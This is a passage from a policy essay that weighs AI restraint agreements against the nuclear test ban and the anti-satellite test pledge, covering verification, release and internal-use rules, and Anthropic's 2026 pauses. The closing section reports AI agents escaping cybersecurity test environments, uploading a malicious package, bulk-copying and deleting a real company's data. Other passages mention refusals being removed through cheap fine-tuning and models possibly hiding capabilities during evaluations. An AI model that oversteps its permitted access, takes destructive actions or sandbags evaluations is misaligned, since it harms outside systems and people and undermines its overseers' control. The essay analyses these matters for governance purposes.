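| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the most capable one Anthropic uses internally. The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, so anyone who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it throughout the autumn. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November, with a loss of 0.732 against 0.761 for its best released model.

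This matters most for a rule about internal deployment, because a developer that uses a new model for research may have no reason to release it or tell anyone. US Space Command identified Russia's test within a day. The public learned the loss of Anthropic's August model in December, and only because the company chose to publish it. Anthropic also produced the figures itself, testing its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the form available to the public, so comparisons between the two companies are rough.

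### What nuclear verification suggests for AI

Governments have had this difficulty with nuclear weapons, where some forbidden acts are easy to detect from abroad and others are not. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states have checked three kinds of agreement. For test bans, they use a network of about 300 sensor stations that detect the waves and airborne particles from an explosion. Analysts locate the explosion from the times at which the waves reach different stations, and radioactive material can confirm that it was nuclear. In 2006, the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton. Baker found no known major failure of this system.

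Checking whether a state is secretly building a bomb has been harder. International inspectors at first focused on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites, often with tips from intelligence agencies. Baker reports no known major failure of the stronger system either.

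Training a dangerous model, like Iraq's secret programme, is harder for outsiders to detect than a nuclear explosion because it sends no shock wave or debris across a border. A data centre gives off heat and uses a great deal of electricity whatever its chips are calculating, so these signs don't show whether it is training a dangerous model. A limit on training would therefore need declarations, inspectors and intelligence, as Scher and colleagues propose.

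Baker is cautiously optimistic that governments could manage this. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing a data centre's location is a small concession by comparison. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less. But he says this depends on developing cheap, secure ways to check chips without exposing a company's secrets, and on setting up an initial inspection system, however incomplete, that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. His analysis also assumes that dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, which becomes a less safe assumption as developers learn to train good models with less computing.

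Some of the tools needed to detect a breach exist. Researchers can find large data centres in satellite images. Nvidia's H100 chips can cryptographically prove their identity and the state of their firmware to a remote computer, but this does not reveal whether a training run breaks a rule. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways for a developer to prove which data a model was trained on. Their methods caught a wide range of attempted deceptions, but the experiments used language models much smaller than today's frontier models.

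The more ambitious tools were still designs when Baker wrote. Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and check that the records matched the developer's account of its training runs. Baker suggested combining such chips with several layers of inspection to catch anyone who smuggled them to a secret site or tampered with them. Such a system could support one of Baker's example rules, that training must stop when a model's ability to attack computers reaches a set level. Inspectors would also need a way to test that ability that kept the developer from making its model fail on purpose.

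## Whether forbidding the act reduces the danger

A ban that is easy to verify can still do little to make people safer. Banning an act can prevent the harm the act itself causes, such as debris from a destroyed satellite. It can also slow development of the weapon or capability behind the act, but only if developers need to perform the act to make progress. People who fear superintelligence mostly want to slow development, and a ban can fail to do that even if everyone obeys it. The 1963 nuclear test ban is the best-documented case, because governments have counted the explosions and scientists have measured the radiation.

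### Nuclear tests before and after 1963

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion strengthened the belts of charged particles around the Earth, and the radiation disabled six satellites, four of them American, one British and one Soviet. Explosions in the air did wider harm because they spread radioactive fallout around the world. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders.

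The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere since they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. States have carried out about 502 atmospheric tests, with a combined yield of 440 megatons, according to the reference site Nuclear Power, which cites the UN's scientific committee on radiation. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but their tests made up only about 30 of the 440 megatons.

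The average annual dose from fallout fell from about 130 microsieverts (a unit of radiation dose) in 1963 to about 10 in recent years, according to Radiation Dosimetry's *What is Nuclear Fallout*. Natural sources give people about 2,400 microsieverts a year, so fallout added roughly 5 per cent to that at its peak.

The average yearly dose from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, fell from 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 to 0.01 in 1999, about a seven-hundredth of its earlier level, according to *Changes in Tritium in Radioactive Fallout over Time* from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Half of any tritium decays in 12.3 years, so decay alone would have left about an eighth after 37 years. Most of the rest of the drop came from tritium mixing into the oceans. The treaty stopped the largest testers from adding more fallout, while natural processes reduced the dose from what was already there.

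The ban did not stop the testing, however. These are approximate totals for the two largest testers:

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests after 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 | 680 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 490 |

About two thirds of US and Soviet nuclear tests came after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and all of those were underground. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before. The United States averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with about 24 a year from 1951 to 1958.

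Part of the reason was that America's military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up an ambitious programme of underground tests, and President Kennedy promised the Senate that it would. The weapons kept improving, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

The treaty probably did slow work that nobody could move underground. Armies could no longer set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to study their effects on radar and satellites. Very large bombs also became impractical to test. The Soviet Union had exploded one of about 50 megatons in 1961, whereas the largest American underground test, in 1971, was about 5 megatons. But both countries were already losing interest in very large bombs because more accurate missiles made smaller warheads sufficient.

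So the ban almost ended the harm from its members' tests but barely slowed their weapons development. It would have slowed that development much more if underground testing had not been such a good substitute.

### What continued in space without debris

A state barred from destructive tests can still fly an anti-satellite missile without hitting anything. Project Ploughshares argued that a ban on destructive tests would make it harder to develop reliable weapons. The history of Russia's Nudol, the missile that destroyed Cosmos 1408, gives little support to this argument.

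Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists eleven known or suspected Nudol flights. The attempts in August 2014 and April 2015 failed at launch or soon after. Several later flights probably tested only the rocket. Russia first fired the missile from its mobile launcher in March 2018, and three flights between December 2018 and December 2020 reached about 500 kilometres. The eleventh flight, in November 2021, hit the satellite at about 470 kilometres.

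A worldwide ban on destructive tests would have prohibited only that last flight. By then Russia had already shown that the missile could climb higher than the target. The hit did not complete the weapon's development either, because three years later the foundation still judged that Russia's direct-ascent weapons were not operational.

All eleven listed flights took place before the American pledge. Nudol is therefore evidence of how far a developer can get without making debris, but not of what Russia has done since 2022. There are some signs that work continues. The Ukrainian organisation StateWatch studied documents projecting that consumption of one resin used in the missile would grow sevenfold in two years, to 840 kilograms in 2026. A supply plan is weaker evidence than a flight, since the factory may not have met it.

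China has learned even more from tests without lasting debris. It has run more than a dozen anti-satellite tests since 2005, and only the 2007 test left long-lived fragments, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). In 2006 an interceptor passed close to a satellite without striking it. In 2013 a rocket climbed to about 30,000 kilometres, not far below the orbit of early-warning satellites. China called the launch a scientific experiment, but the foundation thinks the evidence fits an anti-satellite test better. By 2021 American intelligence agencies had concluded that China had fielded missiles to destroy satellites in low orbit, although it had destroyed only one satellite, in 2007.

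China also announced missile-interception tests in June 2022 and April 2023, after the American pledge, and described them much as it had described earlier suspected anti-satellite tests. Nobody has shown publicly that the 2022 and 2023 tests had anything to do with satellites. In September 2025 China displayed a new interceptor, the HQ-29, at a parade in Beijing. Defense News (2025) reported that some commentators think it could also attack satellites. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Chinese military magazine that puts the HQ-29's reach at 2,000 kilometres, which would cover all of low Earth orbit.

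The United States has kept its pledge and added weapons that the pledge does not cover. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged them on 14 September 2026, calling them "on-orbit space control weapons". Asked for details, he said he had chosen the phrase carefully and would only repeat it (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested on X that he might mean jammers, which interfere with a satellite's signals and leave no debris. She told Smith that Russia and China have such jammers and that she assumes the United States does too.

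The law allows many such weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. Meink also said that the country's planned orbital interceptors had gone from contract to flight-ready hardware in less than a year. An orbital interceptor that struck a satellite in a test could produce as much debris as a ground-launched missile, and the pledge would not cover that test.

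### How much of this the pledge explains

Critics can't fairly blame the pledge for what Russia and China have built, since neither country took the pledge. Orbital weapons are also much older than the pledge. The Soviet Union tested them about twenty times between 1968 and 1982.

There is only weak evidence for a subtler charge, that the pledge pushed its members towards other weapons by closing off one kind of test. Samson and Brett (2026) report in *The Counterspace Surge* that France, Germany and Japan, which have all made the pledge, now want "bodyguard" satellites, which could escort a valuable satellite or attack someone else's. But India wants them too, and it has not made the pledge. None of the three pledging countries had ever destroyed a satellite, so they had no missile tests to replace.

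The pace of change doesn't suggest a diversion either. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the analyst Clayton Swope said he could not point to anything in the past year that differed much from earlier years. He saw the same jamming, cyberattacks and close approaches between satellites, only a little more of them. Samson, another panelist, attributed the growth to how much armed forces now depend on space. That dependence would have developed with or without a promise about missile tests.

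The absence of destructive tests since the pledge is weak evidence that the pledge has worked, because a gap this long could easily have happened by chance. From 2007 to 2021 there were four destructive direct-ascent tests in fifteen years. If states had continued testing at random at that rate, the chance of no tests in the next five years would be *e* to the power −(5 × 4/15), or about 26 per cent. Counting from 1985 instead gives five tests in 37 years and raises the chance to about 51 per cent. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than a hundred nuclear weapons in the air in 1962 and none after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which chance cannot explain.

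### Dangerous abilities as by-products

Unlike nuclear and missile engineers, who had to set out to build a weapon, an AI developer can produce a dangerous ability while training a model for something else. Similarly, a state that builds missile defences acquires a way to hit satellites.

A model can learn computer hacking skills from general training. The text it learns to predict in pretraining includes a great deal of program code, and to predict code well it has to pick up how programs behave. The developer then trains it on practical tasks, such as repairing software, and rewards it when the repair works. The model gets better at spotting where a program does something its author did not intend. Defenders and attackers both start by finding such flaws. Attackers must then do more, including writing code that exploits the flaw, but general practice in programming and in carrying out long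 tasks improves those skills too.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a model that the researchers' company used to design medicines, which penalised molecules likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical weapons, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the model sought toxicity. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these molecules, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one. But a rule against designing chemical weapons would not have kept the ability out of the model, because a model needs to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them.

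A developer complying with a ban on a particular use usually trains its model to refuse such requests and monitors customers for attempts to get around the refusals. Both measures limit how people can use the model but leave the knowledge in it mostly intact. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on ten examples of harmful answers, which cost less than 20 cents. OpenAI could respond by checking customers' training data. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that once people have downloaded it.

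Some abilities are easier to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about dangerous biology from the data before training. The resulting models resisted learning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training, and remained about as good at other things. However, they could still use the dangerous information if someone gave it to them in a prompt, and they were far smaller than a frontier model. The method suits specialised knowledge that few customers need. It would not work for hacking, because removing everything useful for hacking would mean removing most of programming.

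This seriously limits act bans for AI, but it doesn't make them useless. A promise not to attack hospitals with AI protects hospitals from the governments that keep it, just as the 1963 treaty protected people from fallout. The promise doesn't reduce the next model's ability to attack hospitals.

### How quickly abilities spread

Once a capability exists, more and more people who never accepted the rule can obtain it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in October.

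The two figures come from different measurements, so they do not show that the gap closed during the autumn. Both also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's best internal model in September already scored higher than anything it sold, so the gap between open models and the best that exist is longer than three months. Benchmarks can also overstate how well a model would do on a real network. Anyone may download a large open-weight model, but running one at full speed takes expensive hardware.

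Even so, the gap between closed and open models sets a rough limit on what a rule for closed models can achieve. If the leading closed developers prevented every forbidden use of their systems, a criminal might have to wait about half a year for an open model with the same ability. Defenders could use that time to repair software, but it is much shorter than governments usually take to negotiate an agreement.

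Open release also makes non-members matter more than they did in 1963. French and Chinese tests added some fallout but did not give anyone else a bomb. If one developer outside an AI agreement publishes a capable model, everyone gets the ability, including people in the countries that agreed. A ban on publishing the weights of certain models would address this directly by slowing the spread of abilities from the leading companies to everyone else, though it would have much less effect on how fast the leaders advance.

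### Release rules and internal deployment

A rule about releasing a model's weights or giving the public access to it applies when outsiders get to use the model. By then, the developer has already trained it and may have been using it for months.

The European Union's AI Act has this gap. Its duties for the makers of general-purpose models mostly begin when a company places a model on the EU market. According to the act's preamble, a model used only internally generally falls outside these duties, unless the internal processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state, but it still lets them use the model.

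In this respect a release rule resembles the 1963 treaty, which moved testing underground, where it did less harm to the public but still improved the weapons. A ban on release would protect people from misuse by customers, but the company could still use the model to develop the next one. Anthropic's present pause on general releases, for example, lets it use new models for research after a short wait. Some dangers would remain, such as theft of the model or a model acting against its developer's wishes inside the company's own systems.

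A long ban on release could still slow development indirectly. Companies pay for chips partly with revenue from new models, so a company that could not sell its new models would have less money for the next training run. A short ban would have little such effect, particularly on a company with rich investors.

A ban on internal use would be different, because using a model for AI research helps develop the next one. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On these rough figures, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1. Without it, the pace would drop to about 1.2, a 40 per cent reduction. The true figure could be quite different, since the 80 per cent is a subjective judgement and the company would reorganise its work. The effect would still be much larger than any ban on a customer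 use could be expected to have, even though the rule forbids only an act.

### What would show that a ban slowed a capability

After an AI ban, governments would want to know whether it had only ended a harm, as the 1963 treaty did, or was also holding back the dangerous capability. Fewer incidents would not be enough to tell, because attacks might fall when companies watched their customers more closely, even as the models became steadily better at carrying them out.

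The most informative evidence would come from comparing the ability the ban is meant to slow with related abilities it leaves alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores for hacking and ordinary programming had both been rising by 20 points a year. In the year after a ban, programming rises by 20 points and hacking by only 12. Hacking is then 8 points below its old trend, which is about five months of progress. If both scores had slowed equally, a chip shortage would be a more likely explanation than the ban.

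Evaluators would have to choose the tests before the ban began, so that nobody could pick the most flattering ones afterwards. They would need to test the best internal models as well as the released ones, because a company that stopped releasing its strongest models would otherwise appear to have slowed down. They would also have to check that models were not hiding what they could do. Comparing developers that accepted the ban with those that did not would help, provided that the two groups were otherwise similar. They might not be, since the developers most willing to accept a ban may be those least interested in the capability.

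Small effects would be very hard to detect. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so even a fall from 2 to 1.2 would stay within that range. Evaluators who kept the same tests and assumptions before and after a ban could probably detect a change that large, but they might not detect a slowdown of a tenth.

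## Whether states and companies would give up something valuable

A ban on using new models for AI research would probably slow AI far more than a ban on any customer use, so developers would be much less willing to accept it. The American satellite pledge is little help in judging whether they would, because the United States gave up almost nothing by making it. By the earlier inequality, abstaining is worthwhile when *d* + *p* × *r* exceeds *v*, that is, when the damage the act would do to the actor plus the gain the actor can expect from influencing its rival exceeds the value of the act. Nobody can measure these quantities for frontier AI, but the events of 2026 give a rough idea of each.

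### The value of going ahead

Anthropic's accounts, published before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, are unusually detailed evidence of what a company stands to lose. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which Nolan thinks may reflect competitors cutting their own prices. A company in that market would probably lose customers if it stopped improving its models.

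Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It will have to pay most of this whether or not it trains anything with the chips, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. It already had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because computing bought at short notice is expensive.

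These figures allow a crude estimate of what a short delay might cost. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $25 billion in the next quarter and rise about 19 per cent every six weeks. A company that fell six weeks behind that path would earn about 16 per cent less in that quarter, or roughly $4 billion less. This estimate is too high if much of the growth comes from models already on sale, and too low if customers leave for a rival and don't return.

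AI's value to governments is military and economic. Kühn and Williams found that many governments expect AI to help decide future wars. President Trump rejected the AI companies' calls for regulation in September 2026 and has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But his government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's, according to the commentator Michael Parekh in *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026).

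Some people who want AI to slow down still cite rivalry with China as a reason not to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Those controls are a way to hold China back without the United States restraining itself, so they give Washington less reason to offer its own restraint in exchange for China's.

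### What Anthropic gave up in November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for a law on frontier AI and describes what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

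Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that its filters for catching misuse were not good enough for more capable models and that the pause had pushed back some launches. The company had also limited its own use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Several news reports conflated the delay in pretraining with the pause in releases, but the pause holds back products that Anthropic could sell now, whereas the delay affects a model that does not yet exist. Neither takes current models off the market, a point Rojas (2026) made about the delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

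The third measure is that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it internally for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment.

Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and safeguards, where it had already moved dozens of technical staff (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic may end up giving up more through these transfers than through its other steps, because skilled researchers are scarce and the transfers have no end date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued for this reason that critics should not treat the announcement as merely a delay.

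Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The company had sold $81 billion of shares eleven days earlier, the largest such sale on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could easily afford to wait. One day's share price is weak evidence of cost, though. Some buyers may have been responding to rumours, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption.

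The announcement also benefited the company. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A company that needs to recruit researchers and win over legislators has reason to answer such criticism, which makes its restraint less of a sacrifice.

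### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the November measures would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the median effect of the pretraining delay at only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The forecasters use the model to estimate how much later AI would reach a given milestone if developers adopted a measure. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the model gives a wide range of possible delays, with two to three days as the middle value. The number is small because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. In those six weeks, its staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving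 existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to matter more if developers keep it up as progress accelerates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Both analyses include a wait longer than 14 days because Amodei proposed that a law should begin with 60 to 90 days.

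| Wait before a new model may do capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Every new model has to wait, so the later milestones slip by more than one waiting period. They don't slip by much more, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

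The two analyses agree closely, but they use the same model, so neither confirms the other. If AI speeds up research less than the forecasters assume, waiting before using it would delay progress less. If large pretraining runs matter more than they assume, postponing one by six weeks might delay progress by closer to six weeks. Lifland's group also wants a much longer pause, so it has some reason to find Anthropic's measures inadequate, though it commends Amodei for publishing them and expects the 14-day wait to have a real effect.

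The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and accused Amodei of proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to twelve weeks.

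The small estimates are relevant to how much Anthropic has given up, as well as to safety. If postponing the training run sets its progress back by two or three days, the company has lost very little of its lead. The pause on releases probably costs it more in sales but hardly slows its research.

Amodei would have the law impose a wait of two or three months, four to six times as long as the one he adopted alone. The difference roughly indicates how much competition reduces a company's willingness to hold back. American companies usually lead one another by about two or three months, so a company that waited while its rivals did not could lose its entire lead.

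### The danger to the developer itself

Amodei accepts in principle that a developer should stop, whatever its rivals do, if it expects to lose control of its next model. He believes developers can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland disagrees, expecting that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, not a year or two.

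OpenAI's recent decisions are some evidence that companies change their behaviour when they perceive danger. In August 2026 it said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026). Fortune reported in late September that the company was pausing training a second time, after its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment. CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also escaped such environments over the summer, and that some had broken into real computer systems.

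These pauses resemble an airline grounding its planes after a fault. The company stops to repair something that could hurt its own business, and resumes when it thinks the repair is good enough. This is real restraint, but it depends on the company noticing the fault and bearing the consequences. A model that helped criminals attack hospitals would mostly hurt people outside the company, and a gradual loss of control might produce no early incident for anyone to notice.

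### Whether competitors would follow

Many people in the industry say they want to slow down but can't do it alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

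In the terms of the inequality, the signatories think that *r* is large and *p* is small. They think they would gain a great deal if everyone slowed down, but don't expect their own restraint to make others do so. They gave up little by signing. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, for example, hoped that companies would begin designing these tools before the government got involved.

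Amodei is more hopeful about the effect of example. He calls his strategy a "race to the top" and describes how it works in hiring. When researchers choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies usually become interested in the practice. The spread of outside evaluators with access like an employee's gives this some support. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, a White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and OpenAI has made the same promise. But hosting an evaluator takes a desk and some staff time, while a company that slows its research could lose its position. The hiring argument is weakest where restraint would set a company back the most, since ambitious researchers may prefer the company with the best model.

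In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented two days earlier. It is too early to know whether any of these companies will copy the measures Anthropic announced in November.

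### The antitrust suit

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the same public agreement led four subscribers to AI services to sue the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to offer customers less than they would under competition. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made such an agreement when they endorsed Amodei's call, which the plaintiffs say would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination.

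Publicly endorsing an essay may not amount to an agreement, and the suit may fail. Even so, the suit concerns the weakest part of the case for voluntary restraint. The plaintiffs object only to companies slowing down together, not to one company deciding to do so by itself. But a company that acts alone has to hope that others will copy it. The offer most likely to change a rival's behaviour is a conditional one, in which each company stops only if the others do, and the plaintiffs say such offers are illegal.

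Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. The plaintiffs do not oppose regulation either. If a law made every American developer wait, each could hold back knowing that its domestic rivals had to do the same, but foreign rivals could still go ahead.

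States can agree to restraint without the antitrust risk that companies face. When the United States urged other governments to give up destructive satellite tests, no court could have treated their cooperation as an illegal conspiracy.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei applauded the channel, describing it as a hotline for reporting incidents. Such a line could help if, for instance, an AI system escaped from one country's computers and attacked the other's, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

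Neither arrangement requires the two governments to stop anything. They can hold the dialogue and keep the channel open while they train any model, use it for any research and deploy it in any army. The two presidents' spoken understanding in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI does not restrict AI development either.

The nuclear precedent is ambiguous. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but fear after the Cuban missile crisis may explain both agreements.

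Lifland's group thinks the United States should go further and pause AI research and development now, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. A pause would give up more than the satellite pledge did, so it would be easier to believe and could raise *p* more. Michael Listner's complaint about the pledge, that the United States gave away something it could have traded, would also apply to a pause. China might also use the time to catch up.

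### How many would have to hold back

Four states have destroyed satellites in tests. The number of developers able to train a frontier model depends on how far a company can trail the leader and still count. The antitrust suit names four companies. Adding Meta, the start-ups Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and the Chinese makers of the Kimi and DeepSeek models makes nine, and a looser definition would include more.

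Restraint is more likely to fail with each additional rival. If each rival has an 80 per cent chance of following, as in the earlier example, and the actor gains only if all of them do, the chance that all follow is 51 per cent with three rivals and 17 per cent with eight. In that example, giving up the valuable act was worthwhile only if the chance was above two thirds.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, since a company gains something even if only its closest rivals slow down. It also assumes that each company decides separately, which governments can change. Nearly all of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. If each government bound its own companies, the nine decision-makers would become two, fewer than the number of states that have destroyed satellites.

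The American and Chinese governments could still find it hard to agree. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind the best American ones, or less. A freeze would preserve an American lead, and China objected to the satellite pledge for the same reason. The United States might fear that China would secretly close a gap of a few months.

### Whether costly restraint has begun

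Anthropic's measures can be read as a hopeful sign. Despite fierce commercial competition, the company postponed a training run and held back products it could have sold, although no law required it to and no competitor had promised to do the same. OpenAI had slowed down earlier in the year. Neither company would have held back if the value of going ahead always outweighed everything else. The satellite pledge offers no comparable evidence, because the United States gave up something that had no waiting buyers.

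A sceptic would answer that Anthropic and OpenAI gave up too little to test the claim. Anthropic kept its existing products on sale and its researchers at work, its shares rose, and it can end the measures whenever it likes. OpenAI's second pause, at least, followed a failure of its own security. The AI Futures Project estimates that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

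The sceptic is mostly right that the sacrifices have been small, but the pause on releases is evidence against the strongest sceptical claim, that companies will give up only what is useless to them. So far, companies have accepted modest losses when they thought their own safeguards were inadequate. None has yet let a competitor overtake it for the sake of safety, and no government has asked its companies to.

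January could provide a harder test, because Amodei has said he will postpone pretraining again if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. If OpenAI or Google were then training a larger model, another delay would put Anthropic's lead at risk, so it would be much better evidence than the first six weeks that a company will give up something valuable. If a competitor adopted the 14-day wait, that would suggest that one company's restraint can change what another does.

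## Candidate AI rules: tests, releases and degrees of autonomy

The 2022 pledge forbids one act in a few words, and most readers can tell what would break it. A similar AI pledge would have to be just as narrow. The four candidates below, each a single sentence, cover tests of hacking ability, the publication of model weights, military decisions and AI research. No government has proposed any of them in exactly these words. Each one resembles the satellite pledge to the extent that the act it forbids is discrete, visible, attributable, harmful to bystanders as well as to the actor, and easy to give up.

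### Hacking tests connected to outside systems

*Each party commits not to run a cybersecurity test of an AI agent on a computer connected to systems outside the test.*

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Developers often measure how well an agent can hack with a "capture the flag" exercise. The tester sets up the network of a fictional company, hides secret information on one machine and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. The developer normally removes the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking, because they would interfere with the test. The exercise harms nobody as long as the agent can't reach computers outside the test network.

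In 2026 several developers found that their agents had reached other computers. Anthropic published the fullest account in September, assessing four incidents involving four Claude models. The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. The same outside firm had built all the exercises.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it worked out that it was on the real internet. An early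 version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

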